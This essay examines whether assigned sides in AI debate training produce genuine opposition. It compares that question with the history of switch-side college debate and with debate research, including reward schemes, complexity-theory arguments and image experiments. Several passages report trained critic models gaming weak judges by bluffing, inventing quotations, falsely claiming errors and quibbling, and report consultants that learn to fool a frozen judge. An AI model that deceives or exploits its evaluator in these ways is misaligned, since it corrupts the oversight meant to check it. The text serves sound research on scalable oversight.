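# Do assigned adversarial roles produce genuine opposition in AI debate?

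## How AI debate assigns sides, and what would count as genuine opposition

In debate training, two AI models argue over a question, a judge decides which of them won, and the debaters learn from the verdict. The judge may be a person or another model, often one weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In many later versions, the experimenters assign each debater a position, regardless of what it would have answered on its own. Such a debater might search hard for real flaws in its opponent's case. It might also raise token objections, attack every claim by reflex, or shift towards whatever arguments the judge favours.

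Debate is one proposed remedy for a weakness in how developers now train models. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or program gives it a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When people give the scores, the procedure works only as well as they can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful rather than be truthful. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect judging to get harder as systems match or exceed human ability on a wide range of tasks. Debate could help because a second system of equal strength can point out flaws that the judge would miss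 alone.

The judge can be an AI model. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which nobody can mark quickly. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect developers to use current models to score the training of the next generation, so the judge will almost inevitably be weaker than the model it judges. They also suspect that a model optimised hard enough against any fixed judge will find the judge's errors. Winning through those errors, rather than through better answers or arguments, is called judge exploitation, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing it as an open problem.

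### The rules of the 2018 game

The game that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each agent aims to maximise its own chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

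The rules explicitly allow both agents to give the same answer in step 2. Later in the paper, the authors note that the agents, unlike lawyers or competitive debaters, choose what they argue for, "including both arguing for the same thing". They consider this a virtue because neither agent has the job of fooling the human. Under the suggested instruction, the judge picks whoever said the most useful true thing, so one agent can still win when both give the same answer.

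"AI Safety via Debate" uses the choice of a holiday destination as its running example. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice opposes Bali because she loses otherwise, not because anyone told her to. She cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, since an agent that changes its argument has conceded. After training, the developer can stop once the agents have given their opening answers and use the answer without the debate.

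All this rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In support, the paper offers an argument from complexity theory and a small experiment with images. The experiment did fix the sides in advance, though, making one player honest and the other a liar, because honesty is the winning strategy if the honest player beats any liar. For trials with human players, the paper recommends assigning sides at random, because two people might both tell the truth simply because they prefer to. Assigned sides were therefore a way to test the game rather than part of its rules.

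Irving and colleagues proposed training the agents by self-play, in which a model plays against itself or copies of itself. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the proposal, likened this to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go the same way. Self-play keeps the two sides matched in strength, and as one side improves, the other faces a harder task. But the opponent is usually the same network under a different prompt. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model played both Alice and Bob, and its games in both roles updated the same weights.

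Their scoring was constant-sum: the two rewards for the verdict always add up to the same total. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If a fraction *r* of the votes went to Alice, she received *r* and Bob received 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25. A zero-sum game would give Bob −*r* instead. Adding 1 to all of Bob's rewards doesn't change his best strategy, so the two schemes create the same incentives.

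### Three ways of fixing a side

An experimenter can assign a side by telling the debater in its prompt to attack a solution or defend an answer. This takes little effort to set up or change, but it works only to the extent that the model follows its prompt, and further training can make the model follow it less closely.

A reward can also give a critic a side. A critic that earns points only when the judge rejects a solution has a side, even if no one mentions it. Kenton and colleagues describe their own format as a critique turn without assigned sides, which is accurate as far as the choice of answers goes. But because Bob's reward is 1 − *r*, he gains only if the judge rejects the solution. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, recommends deliberately creating a similar incentive, in which a critic succeeds by finding faults and never by reaching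 agreement, because models trained on human preferences already lean towards agreeing.

The remaining way is to assign the debater an answer to defend. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates over questions about a long passage that the judge could not see. Each question had two possible answers, and one model wrote an argument for each. The judge's output included a raw score for each option, *a* for answer A and *b* for answer B. The argument for A earned *a* − *b*, and the argument for B earned *b* − *a*. (An added reward for general quality turned out to be unnecessary.) Because the reward also favored the assigned answer, each debater's side was about as firm as a side can be. But the debaters never saw each other's arguments, so a debate can have perfectly opposed sides without either debater responding to the other.

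Some formats fix one side and leave the other open. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, distinguish assigned-role debate from open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the same model would pick if asked directly and its opponent has to defend the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead use a proposer, which writes a solution, and a critic, which makes a final decision to agree or disagree before either gives a speech. Neither has to defend a position it rejects, but if the critic agrees, there is no opposition on that question.

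The same choice affects the baseline against which researchers measure debate. In consultancy, one model or person argues to the judge with no opponent. Michael and colleagues gave their consultant the correct answer half the time, at random, and doubled the length limits so that each round held as much argument as a round of debate. They meant this setup to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the expert is openly dishonest on half the questions. Elasky and colleagues object that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not endorse is an artificially weak baseline, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) concede much the same about their own assigned version. Open consultancy removes this handicap by letting the consultant choose its answer.

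A baseline can also separate the effect of opposition from the effect of seeing two cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a "double consultancy" baseline, in which the judge reads two speeches side by side, one for each answer, from a model trained to argue alone. Anything debate adds beyond this baseline reflects how well the debaters refute each other and how much refutation matters to the judge.

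### When the prompt and the reward disagree

One published debate from the 2026 experiments shows how the prompt and the reward interact. The question concerns three positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, where *E* is *x*/*y* + *y*/*z* + *z*/*x* and *F* is *y*/*x* + *z*/*y* + *x*/*z*. If *E* + *F* = 8, what is the smallest possible value of *E* × *F*?

Alice treated the three fractions in *E* as the roots of a cubic equation. All three roots can be real only if the slope of the cubic is zero somewhere, and Alice took the smallest *E* that allows this, about 3.62. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Bob, writing under a 100-word limit, objected that at this value the cubic has only one real root, so no three positive numbers produce it. Bob was correct, and the judge ruled against Alice.

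Bob's default prompt in these experiments cast it as an "Honest Broker" that must find the one error that changes the outcome if Alice is wrong, or confirm the solution and stop if Alice is right. Alice's actual answer was wrong, so the prompt and the reward both favored criticizing it. If Alice had given the true minimum, 22√11 − 57, or roughly 15.97, the prompt would have required Bob to confirm it. But Bob would have earned nothing if it did so and all eight votes went to Alice, while a complaint about the question's wording that turned two votes would have earned it 0.25.

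Kenton and colleagues found that the reward influenced Bob's behaviour more than the prompt did. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped, but also to quibble over points such as whether the problem referred to real or complex numbers. A second prompt, which told Bob to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that the solution was correct, led to the same behaviour. To determine which side a trained debater is on, readers should therefore look at what it was rewarded for before looking at its instructions.

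### Three tests of genuine opposition

Assigning a debater a side, however firmly, does not determine how the debater argues it. For the purposes of supervision, opposition is genuine if it persists where there is something to dispute, puts more pressure on wrong answers than on right ones, and varies with the question and the opponent.

Persistence means that a critic does not concede too soon. Conceding is a failure only when the solution is flawed, since a correct one leaves nothing to contest. In one variant of the Google DeepMind experiments, a Bob whose prompt told it to mislead the judge missed blatant errors and conceded to openly flawed mathematics early in training. According to *TRACE*, panels of copies of one model that differ only in their contexts tend to agree prematurely.

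Sensitivity to truth is harder to measure, because a critic with an assigned side attacks right and wrong solutions alike. Its attacks may still sway the judge more when the solution is wrong. The force of a critique is the share of the judge's votes against a solution after reading the critique, minus the share against it when the judge reads the solution alone. Sensitivity requires the average force to be greater on wrong solutions than on right ones. A critic that raises the judge's rejection rate by 40 percentage points on wrong solutions and 5 on right ones meets this requirement, even though it never agrees with a solution. A critic that raises it by 30 points on both does not, because it only makes the judge harsher.

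The measure depends on the judge as well as the critic, so a credulous judge can make a good critic look useless. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the critic's own agree-or-disagree verdicts separately from the judge's. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, Bob began bluffing. It routinely invented quotations, which work equally well against any solution, or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

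Counting objections does not show whether opposition is genuine. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which describes a method of training a model on disagreement, warns that a rate of disagreement cannot distinguish a real challenge from a staged one, because both produce disagreement. If four solutions in ten are wrong, a critic that objects to four in ten at random has the right rate. The paper's more telling evidence comes from a control that removed the content of the disagreement, along with the supervision that depended on it. Removing both eliminated roughly half to two thirds of the gain from training.

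A critic's objections are varied if they change with the solution being criticized. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found in their transcripts that Bob tried to name specific mistakes where they occurred. It also filled its critiques with bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution for its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. That sort of attack would fit a different solution just as well. The narrowing of a trained model's outputs to a few patterns is called mode collapse, and it isn't always so obvious. A critic that always checks the arithmetic and never the assumptions may be right in every objection it makes and still leave a whole class of errors unchallenged.

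These tests don't measure whether the debater believes what it argues. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want Bob to behave like a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the truth. On their account, the protocol still works as intended if Bob lies, because only Alice's first answer is ultimately used. A sincere critic, meanwhile, can overlook the flaw and concede. Research on human groups distinguishes a devil's advocate, who is appointed to argue against the group's view, from an authentic dissenter, who holds the dissenting view. For a language model, the nearest measurable thing to a held view is probably the answer it gives when asked directly, though this is only a rough stand-in for belief. The 2024 version of open debate used that answer to choose the first debater's side.

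Debate teachers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In switch-side debate, students take turns arguing for and against the same motion. American educators have disputed since the 1950s whether this teaches students to test an argument or only to perform one. The oldest objection is that people should not argue in public for what they do not believe.

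## The view that an opponent must believe what it argues

Theodore Roosevelt made this objection to college debating in 1913, in a chapter of autobiography that Hicks and Greene, two scholars of communication, trace to *The Outlook* magazine. He regretted not having studied elocution at Harvard but was glad not to have practiced the style of debating there. College debaters argued whichever side they drew, and he thought this taught them that their convictions had nothing to do with their arguments. In lines quoted in Rivkin's *Words and Gestures in an Uncrowded Room*, a 1956 profile of Harvard's debaters, he said colleges should produce young men with "ardent convictions on the side of the right", while contest debating trained a speaker to "talk glibly on the side to which he is assigned". He accepted that lawyers have to argue this way, and objected only to bringing the habit into general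 discussion of politics and industry.

The students Rivkin interviewed thought of debating as a sport. One said that almost every argument has a hole, and whoever finds it and attacks it hard enough wins. In the annual contests with Yale and Princeton, the judges had instructions to ignore "the intrinsic merit of the side" and reward the better arguer. Harvard's team had won 81 percent of its 215 debates the year before. If judges always picked the better side, a team that argued the better and worse sides equally often would win about half its debates. Rivkin doesn't report how often Harvard argued the better side, but the record suggests that skill decided most of these debates, as Roosevelt had complained.

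### The China topic and Murphy's objection

By the 1950s, switch-side debate was routine at tournaments, and teams usually split their preliminary rounds evenly between affirmative and negative. The national topic for 1954–55 was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China, at a time when Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists was only beginning to weaken. *COMMIES TAKE OVER DEBATE!!* (2006), a blog's transcription of *New York Times* reports from that autumn, describes the dispute that followed. Four state teachers colleges in Nebraska refused the topic. Herbert Cushing, the president of one of them, objected to having debaters "spend half their time to argue the Communist side". West Point and Annapolis banned their students from debating it, and the Army explained that national policy on the question was already settled. President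 Eisenhower said he would have let them take part.

Most of this dispute was about which subjects students could safely discuss. Colleges that refused to debate the topic said that arguments for recognizing Communist China were Soviet propaganda, and The Harvard Crimson's *Debating Danger* (1954) called the refusals a "freezing of thought". Roosevelt's question, whether students should argue for what they reject, hardly came up, and Greene and Hicks's later chapter, *Debating Conviction*, describes that side of the controversy as "rather muted" during the dispute over China. They also think the dispute tied college debate to free speech in the public mind. Afterwards, an objection to debating both sides could look like an attack on free discussion.

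Richard Murphy argued that debaters should believe what they argue in "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides", published in *The Speech Teacher* in January 1957. As Greene and Hicks report the argument, Murphy held that debate is a form of public speaking, where a "public statement is a public commitment". A student who argues for a policy without believing in it breaks that norm, however good the argument is. Murphy also objected that tournaments made willingness to argue both sides a condition of entry, so students with firm convictions had to set them aside or stay at home. Some tournaments avoided this by letting teams keep to one side throughout, though the organisers then needed equal numbers of affirmative and negative teams.

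Defenders of the practice replied that a debate is like a laboratory, where students can try out arguments safely because nobody takes them as pledges. The disagreement is therefore partly factual, since it depends on whether listeners think debaters are committed to what they argue. The events of 1954 give Murphy some support. Representative Edward Robeson of Virginia wrote to warn a Duke student against taking the affirmative, and asked for the student's home address. At least one director of debate avoided the affirmative for fear that people would mistake the students for communists and perhaps investigate them. In these cases outsiders treated assigned speech as a commitment, or the director expected them to. A tournament judge who knows the rules would be much less likely to make that mistake.

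### What the practice does to the debater

*Debating Conviction* restates an argument that Greene and Hicks made at length in *Lost Convictions* (2005), and which people easily confuse with Murphy's. The argument starts from Dennis Day's 1966 defence of switch-side debate. Day thought that fanatics, who have too much conviction, were the real danger to democracy, and that students should therefore practise arguing against their own beliefs. A student with strong feelings about abortion would learn to detach from them for the length of a debate, and to value debate itself as a fair way of making decisions. Greene and Hicks call the original belief a first-order conviction and the attachment to the procedure a second-order one.

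In their account, this transfer produces a tolerant, detached citizen who values free expression above any policy. During the Cold War, such people could see their tolerance as proof that the United States differed from the Soviet Union. Greene and Hicks compare the debater to a trainee art critic, who has to stop being a fan and learn to enjoy criticism. This detachment takes training that only some people get, and it has long served as a sign of social class. It also resembles the distance that analysts and other professionals rely on when they present their judgments as impartial.

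None of this means that debaters are dishonest, and Greene and Hicks write that they never meant that students should argue from first-order convictions. They are concerned with what years of practice do to people. Murphy objects to the act of speaking itself, so the objection would apply to a student's very first debate even if the student came away unchanged. Proof that every listener knew the sides were assigned would answer Murphy's objection but not Greene and Hicks's claim. Testing their claim would require comparing debaters with similar people who never debated, or with themselves before they started. Greene and Hicks draw on the history of the dispute, which is better evidence of what teachers hoped debate would do to students than of what it did.

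Some later critics think detachment harms some debaters more than others. Lawrence Grandpre, whom Greene and Hicks discuss, argues that tournament debate treats black suffering as one more reason for or against a proposal, of interest only because it might win the round. White students can even use black radical writing to beat the black students it was meant to empower. *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on the debate site The 3NR, reports that teams at tournaments were quoting *Lost Convictions* itself to attack switch-side debate. It offers passages for their opponents to quote in reply, though the rules required neither team to believe what it read out.

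Critics still raise the complaint about formation. Ethics Unwrapped's *Debating Debate* quotes a 2019 newspaper article by Jonathan Ellis and Francesca Hovagimian, who call school debate an exercise in "reasoning with an agenda" and partly blame it for the state of political argument. They prefer the Ethics Bowl, in which students reach their own conclusions and then defend them. Ethics Unwrapped replies that the article offers no evidence that politicians who used to debate are more partisan in their reasoning than those who didn't. The reply is right on that point, though a list of politicians would be poor evidence either way.

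### Why a role-player may be a poor opponent

The epistemic version of the view doesn't depend on the arguments so far. It holds that assigned opposition works badly because the other people in the discussion learn less from a role-player. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist whose experiments compare devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't argue with a person who is pretending. Groups appoint a devil's advocate because they expect to hear the same information they would get from a real dissenter, without the bad feeling. Nemeth thinks people reconsider because someone in front of them really believes something else, not because of the information, and compares the effect to a smack on the head.

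Part of this could be sensible inference by the listener. Suppose a committee member sincerely objects to 60 percent of flawed plans and 20 percent of sound ones. The objection is three times as likely when the plan is flawed, so a listener who had thought the chances even should now put the chance of a flaw at 75 percent, before considering any of the reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the listener learns nothing from the fact of the objection and can be persuaded only by its content. A listener who can't assess the content, as a weak judge usually can't, learns very little from the devil's advocate.

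The other difficulty is that a role-player has no belief to give up. A sincere opponent can explain which reason their view rests on, and may abandon the view if that reason fails. Someone playing a part can keep replacing beaten arguments with new ones indefinitely. This might matter for debate's capacity to correct itself, which *Forensics as Scholarship* (Goodnight and Mitchell, 2008) connects with the personal risk that debaters take. It describes the argument theorist Douglas Ehninger's idea that debate is "person-risking", because participants expose their own commitments to criticism. A debater with no commitment on the question can't discover by losing that a belief of theirs was wrong.

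Nemeth allows something close to an exception. After deciding to buy a stock, the investment firm Finchwood Capital requires someone to spend several days on a memo explaining why the decision is wrong, and then to answer questions. Nemeth calls this "a clone of authentic dissent" and about as close as a group can get without a real dissenter. The writer's position is still assigned, as it would be in a debate tournament. The memo differs from ordinary devil's advocacy in the amount of work and the questioning, so belief may matter partly because people who hold a view have usually spent longer looking for reasons, which an assigned opponent could also do.

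The philosopher Agnes Callard has argued both sides of this question, in an essay for The Point. In a college class in 1993, Callard spoke against allowing comments made "just for the sake of argument". Callard, who admits to having been playing devil's advocate at the time, argued that conversation depends on trust and that only people who say what they believe can learn from others or teach them anything. The class agreed and banned devil's advocacy for the rest of the year.

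Callard's sincere view is favourable to the devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the office in the sixteenth century to argue against each proposed saint, and its holder, like a defence attorney, didn't need to believe the case. Groups tend to discuss what most members already know, because the members want to get along. Someone whose job is to resist agreement is better placed to look for what only one or two of them know. Pope John Paul II weakened the office in 1983, and he canonised more saints than the Church had in the previous four centuries of the process. That fits Callard's argument but is weak evidence for it, because the additional saints were not necessarily mistaken choices, and he may have weakened the office because he wanted more saints.

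The defence applies only when the advocate has a subordinate job, which for Callard is to check a view that the group already favours. People who appoint themselves to this job often go too far, as Callard did in 1993 by winning over the whole class when a few doubts would have been enough. Two contractors competing for the same job are not devil's advocates, because neither is checking a settled view. By that standard, a critic that responds to another model's solution is closer to the Church's official than two debaters who each defend an answer, although rewarding the critic for winning outright pushes it to go too far, as Callard describes.

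The classroom story also counts against part of Nemeth's explanation, because nobody knew the speech was a performance and so nobody discounted it. Much the same happened in November 1954, when the television programme *See It Now* showed two Princeton students winning a debate in favour of recognising China and then explaining that they personally opposed recognition. Listeners who don't know that a speaker is playing a role can't discount it, and they may take the speech as a statement of what the speaker believes.

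### What carries over to AI debaters

University of Georgia's *The Project and Switch Side Debate* argues that the two camps in college debate rarely engage with each other. One camp calls switch-side debate educational while the other calls it unethical, and nobody settles how to weigh the two claims. An argument about AI debate could stall in the same way unless it separates the moral objection from the epistemic one.

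Murphy's moral objection applies only if the speaker has convictions to betray and the public is entitled to rely on what the speaker says. It is unclear whether language models have such convictions. The people who run the debate can tell the judge that they assigned the sides, so nobody has to take a speech as a pledge. AI debate is also closer to a courtroom, which Roosevelt exempted, than to a political meeting. If models do have convictions, it might be wrong to make them argue against those convictions, but the debates could still be useful to a judge. The claim about formation applies to AI more easily than Murphy's does, because training changes a model by design and could make it readier to argue for falsehoods elsewhere.

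The epistemic objection requires only that a model argues differently for an answer it would give if asked directly than for one it would reject, whether or not the model has a conscience. Nemeth and Callard were discussing people, so the following predictions about AI are inferred from their arguments. One is that a model defending an answer it would reject argues worse. It would offer fewer specific reasons, and would concede sooner or fall back on points that fit any question. The other is that it argues just as fluently but misleads, by inventing evidence or leaving out whatever hurts its case. The first failure would reduce the number of wins, but the second might not, so researchers would have to check the model's statements to detect it.

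The jolt that Nemeth likens to a smack on the head is the part of her account least likely to apply to AI debate. It depends on how people react to someone who openly disagrees with them, and a judge model reading a transcript may not react that way. The prediction about the debater's own arguments does not depend on this jolt.

Testing that prediction takes care because the answers a capable model rejects are mostly wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right. The answer it rejects is false on those 80 questions and true on the other 20. If the model argues badly for rejected answers overall, the reason may be that most of them are false, as Irving and colleagues would expect. On the 20 questions it got wrong, the model has to defend a true answer it did not choose. If belief is what matters, the model should argue worse there than a second model of similar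 ability that chose the true answer by itself.

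## The view that an incentive to win is enough

The opposite view is that an opponent needs only a reason to look for flaws, and a reward for winning supplies one whatever the opponent believes. Debate teachers arrived at this position through a dispute over whether debating both sides was ethical. Nicholas Cripe answered Murphy in *The Speech Teacher* in September 1957 with "Debating Both Sides in Tournaments is Ethical", and George Dell published another defence in the same journal in 1958. According to Greene and Hicks, the central disagreement was about when students should form a conviction. Murphy wanted them to have one before they spoke, while the defenders thought they arrived at a sound one by debating.

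### How an assigned side makes students search

Later defenders said more about the work debaters must do to argue an assigned side. According to Steiner and Panetta in *Policy Debate Training*, Star Muir argued in 1993 that switching sides is more than practice in persuasive speaking, because debaters have to understand the arguments well enough to build an effective case from them. Teams research one broad topic for a whole season, and they know they will soon have to defend the position they are attacking. That gives them a reason to look for weak points in their favourite case before an opponent does.

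One of their examples is the motion that recreational drug use should be legal. A student who draws the negative side can propose a better way of legalising drugs instead of defending prohibition. A student who favours legalisation but has to argue the negative may therefore compare versions of the policy that they would otherwise never have considered.

Steiner and Panetta offer little direct evidence that assignment improves the search. They cite research finding that members of the Chicago Debate League were significantly more likely to finish high school than comparable students who didn't debate, but this doesn't show that students find better objections when somebody else picks their side. Their argument also supports switching sides more than it supports assignment. They think students who argued only one side would come to identify with it and try to discredit every other position.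 That concern applies to a model trained only as a critic, but not to one that plays both roles in self-play.

Eric English and colleagues replied to Greene and Hicks in 2007, arguing that debating both sides teaches people to take apart absolute divisions between "us" and "them". They also credited the practice with helping to resist McCarthy. Greene and Hicks answered that this equates strong conviction with fanaticism. Neither side asked whether assigned debaters find more errors.

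Government agencies are interested in the method because they want to make better decisions, rather than to educate citizens. *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science* (Mitchell, 2010) describes US agencies working with outside scholars to build structured debates into intelligence assessment and policy planning. Mitchell traces the idea to *dissoi logoi*, the practice of airing several sides of a hard question, which Protagoras taught in ancient Greece. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency hosted the "Water Wars" debates between college debaters, and Steiner and Panetta write that the agency reported that the arguments made a positive contribution. The students did not need to believe their cases. The agency's favourable report is weak evidence, though, without a comparison with what ordinary briefings would have turned up.

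These defences share the claim that being assigned a side makes people look for arguments they would otherwise have missed. Irving and colleagues make a similar claim about AI, but they base it on the scoring rule rather than on education.

### Why a constant-sum reward pays for real flaws

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong and Bob's reward is the fraction of the judge's eight votes it wins, as in the Google DeepMind experiments. A vague complaint might win one vote and earn Bob 0.125, while naming the actual error might win seven and earn 0.875. Bob's opinion of the answer doesn't affect the reward, so a Bob that expected the answer to be right would earn just as much by checking it and finding the error. Training would make that kind of checking more common.

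The reward also affects which answer Alice gives. Suppose a true answer would win 60 percent of the time. A more appealing false answer would win 80 percent of the time if its flaw stayed hidden, but only 10 percent if Bob exposed it. If Bob exposes the flaw with probability *p*, the false answer wins with probability 0.8 − 0.7*p*. This is below 0.6 when *p* exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent, so honesty can be Alice's better strategy even if Bob doesn't catch every lie.

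The central claim in Irving and colleagues is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In practice, a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an opponent only needs to find one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues want the judge to treat one exposed flaw as decisive, even if the rest of the speech was convincing. In tournament debate, by contrast, judges penalise a team for leaving any of its opponent's arguments unanswered.

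Irving and colleagues reject the idea of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has an independent measure of honesty to base the reward on. Two debaters with a shared reward could tell matching lies and both receive it. With a constant-sum reward, each can gain by exposing the other.

### The analogy with PSPACE

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a judge can settle depend on how many moves the debaters make.

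1. With no debaters, the judge answers alone. It can settle the problems in the class P.
2. With one debater, the judge only has to check a solution that the debater supplies. This covers the class NP, which includes puzzles like very large Sudokus, where checking a finished grid is easy even if filling one in appears to be hard.
3. With two moves, Alice proposes something and Bob replies. Alice's proposal is right if it survives every possible reply, and a perfect Bob will give the reply most likely to sink it, so the judge needs to see only that one.
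4. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponential time.

Their example is counting the primes below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. When asked to split the total, she says there are four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob disputes the second count. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second. Two more rounds bring them to a single number, say 15, which Alice now has to call prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5.

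Four rounds were enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰. If Alice had said six, the correct count, Bob would have lost whichever half he challenged, because every count down to the last would also have been correct. Bob attacks in both cases but succeeds only when Alice is wrong, and genuine opposition requires this sensitivity to truth.

The example also partly answers the argument that a devil's advocate always objects, so listeners learn nothing when one does. The judge in the prime game can ignore the fact that Bob objected and learn from how his objection ends.

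Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem assumes optimal play and lets the designer choose a suitable judge for each problem. In the prime game, Bob also has to know how many primes each half really has to tell which half contains the false count. Counting the primes among 2¹⁰⁰ numbers is far more work than any real opponent could do.

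### What finding the flaw costs the honest side

Five years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) took up this problem of computation in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their model assigns one debater to always argue that the answer to a question is yes and the other to always argue that it is no, so which debater is honest depends on the question. They require the honest debater to win with limited computation, even against a liar with unlimited computation.

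Their basic result concerns a procedure that takes *T* steps, uses *S* units of memory and can consult human judgement. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, and the judge's in proportion to *S* log *T*. For a procedure of a million steps, the logarithm is about 20, so the honest debater does twenty times the work of solving the problem alone, give or take a constant factor. The number of human judgements doesn't grow, so for a model that drafts legal contracts, a person might need to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

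This proof relies on opposition. Well-known theorems show that a weak checker can verify the claims of one powerful but untrusted program without an opponent. Those theorems no longer hold when the computation depends on a black box, such as a human rater whose reasoning nobody can write down as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two programs compete.

The 2018 method for checking long simulations could not handle human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. If every step involves some chance, a dishonest Alice can choose a slightly lucky outcome each time, so that no single step looks wrong but the final result is wildly improbable. The 2023 paper gives protocols for this case too, and its authors checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

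The result holds only if the models can write out their reasoning in enough detail that people with unlimited patience could check every step. The theorem doesn't cover a debater that knows an answer by something like intuition and can't break it into checkable steps. The proof also describes debaters that follow the protocol, and it doesn't show that training will produce them.

### The 2018 image experiment

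The 2018 paper tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to name a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four. They then stopped training the network and used it as the judge.

Two players could see the whole image. The honest player named the true digit and the liar named a false one, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel each until they reached the limit. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won. Both players were search programs rather than trained models. They tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. The liar played all nine possible lies for each image and was credited with a win if any of them succeeded.

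The honest player won on 88.9 percent of images with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. Much of that success depended on requiring the liar to name a digit in advance. Without that requirement, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player's win rate dropped to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. The player who moved second also did a little better.

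Most of the lies that worked were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy, for example, to pass off a 5 as an 8. The honest player had every incentive to refute the lie but couldn't show the dark spot where an 8 would have had ink, because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels.

The experiment is an incomplete test of opposition because it compared debate with pixels chosen at random, but never with pixels chosen by one player acting alone. A single well-informed player might have helped the judge just as much.

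### The 2026 repeat

A 2026 repeat of the experiment added consultancy, which the original lacked. It divided each image into 36 square cells and showed the judge four of them. It used MNIST, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, each in an ordinary version and a version with the simplest statistical clues removed, for a total of six datasets. In the debates against a frozen judge, the second agent was a pure critic that named no class of its own and tried only to lower the judge's score for the first agent's class.

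The experimenters could also adjust how strongly the agents optimized for winning, through quantilization. A quantilized agent ranks its options and picks at random from those at the top of the ranking. This group can range from the single best option, which gives perfect play, to all of the options, which gives random play. The main measure was how often the first agent committed to the true class.

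Against the frozen judge, stronger consultants gave worse answers. Between random and perfect play, their accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset, as they learned to find the rare selections of cells that fooled the judge. Debate largely prevented this decline, and with perfect play it was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultancy.

Debate, however, never beat random play by more than 2.9 points. In random play, a consultant shows cells at random, so its best choice is the class the judge favours on average across all possible selections. The critic seems to have kept the first agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses without otherwise helping the judge much.

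In another set of runs, the experimenters kept training the judge on the evidence the agents chose, so that it adapted to selective evidence. When the judge could also see the first agent's answer, consultants on ordinary MNIST committed to the true digit 94.42 percent of the time and the best version of debate reached 94.05 percent, so no form of debate clearly beat consultancy.

This counts against the PSPACE argument in one narrow setting, where the judges were small networks and the debaters made no verbal arguments. The theory predicts that an opponent should help even a competent judge check more than it could alone. A debater who argues in language can do some of the judge's reasoning for it, which is hard to do by showing cells of an image.

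An incentive to win doesn't produce opposition if the rules let both agents draw by giving the same answer, as the 2018 rules do. In the repeat, this problem appeared under a scoring rule in which the second agent named a class straight after the first, and the payoff was the difference between the judge's scores for the two classes. When both agents named the same class, the payoff was zero whatever they revealed, so neither had any reason to show useful cells. Judges that saw only the cells were right about 58 percent of the time on MNIST, slightly below their result with random cells, even though the first agent's answer was right about nine times in ten. When the second agent instead named its class only after all the cells were visible, the judge's accuracy rose to 87.8 percent in the two-turn version.

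### When telling the truth wins

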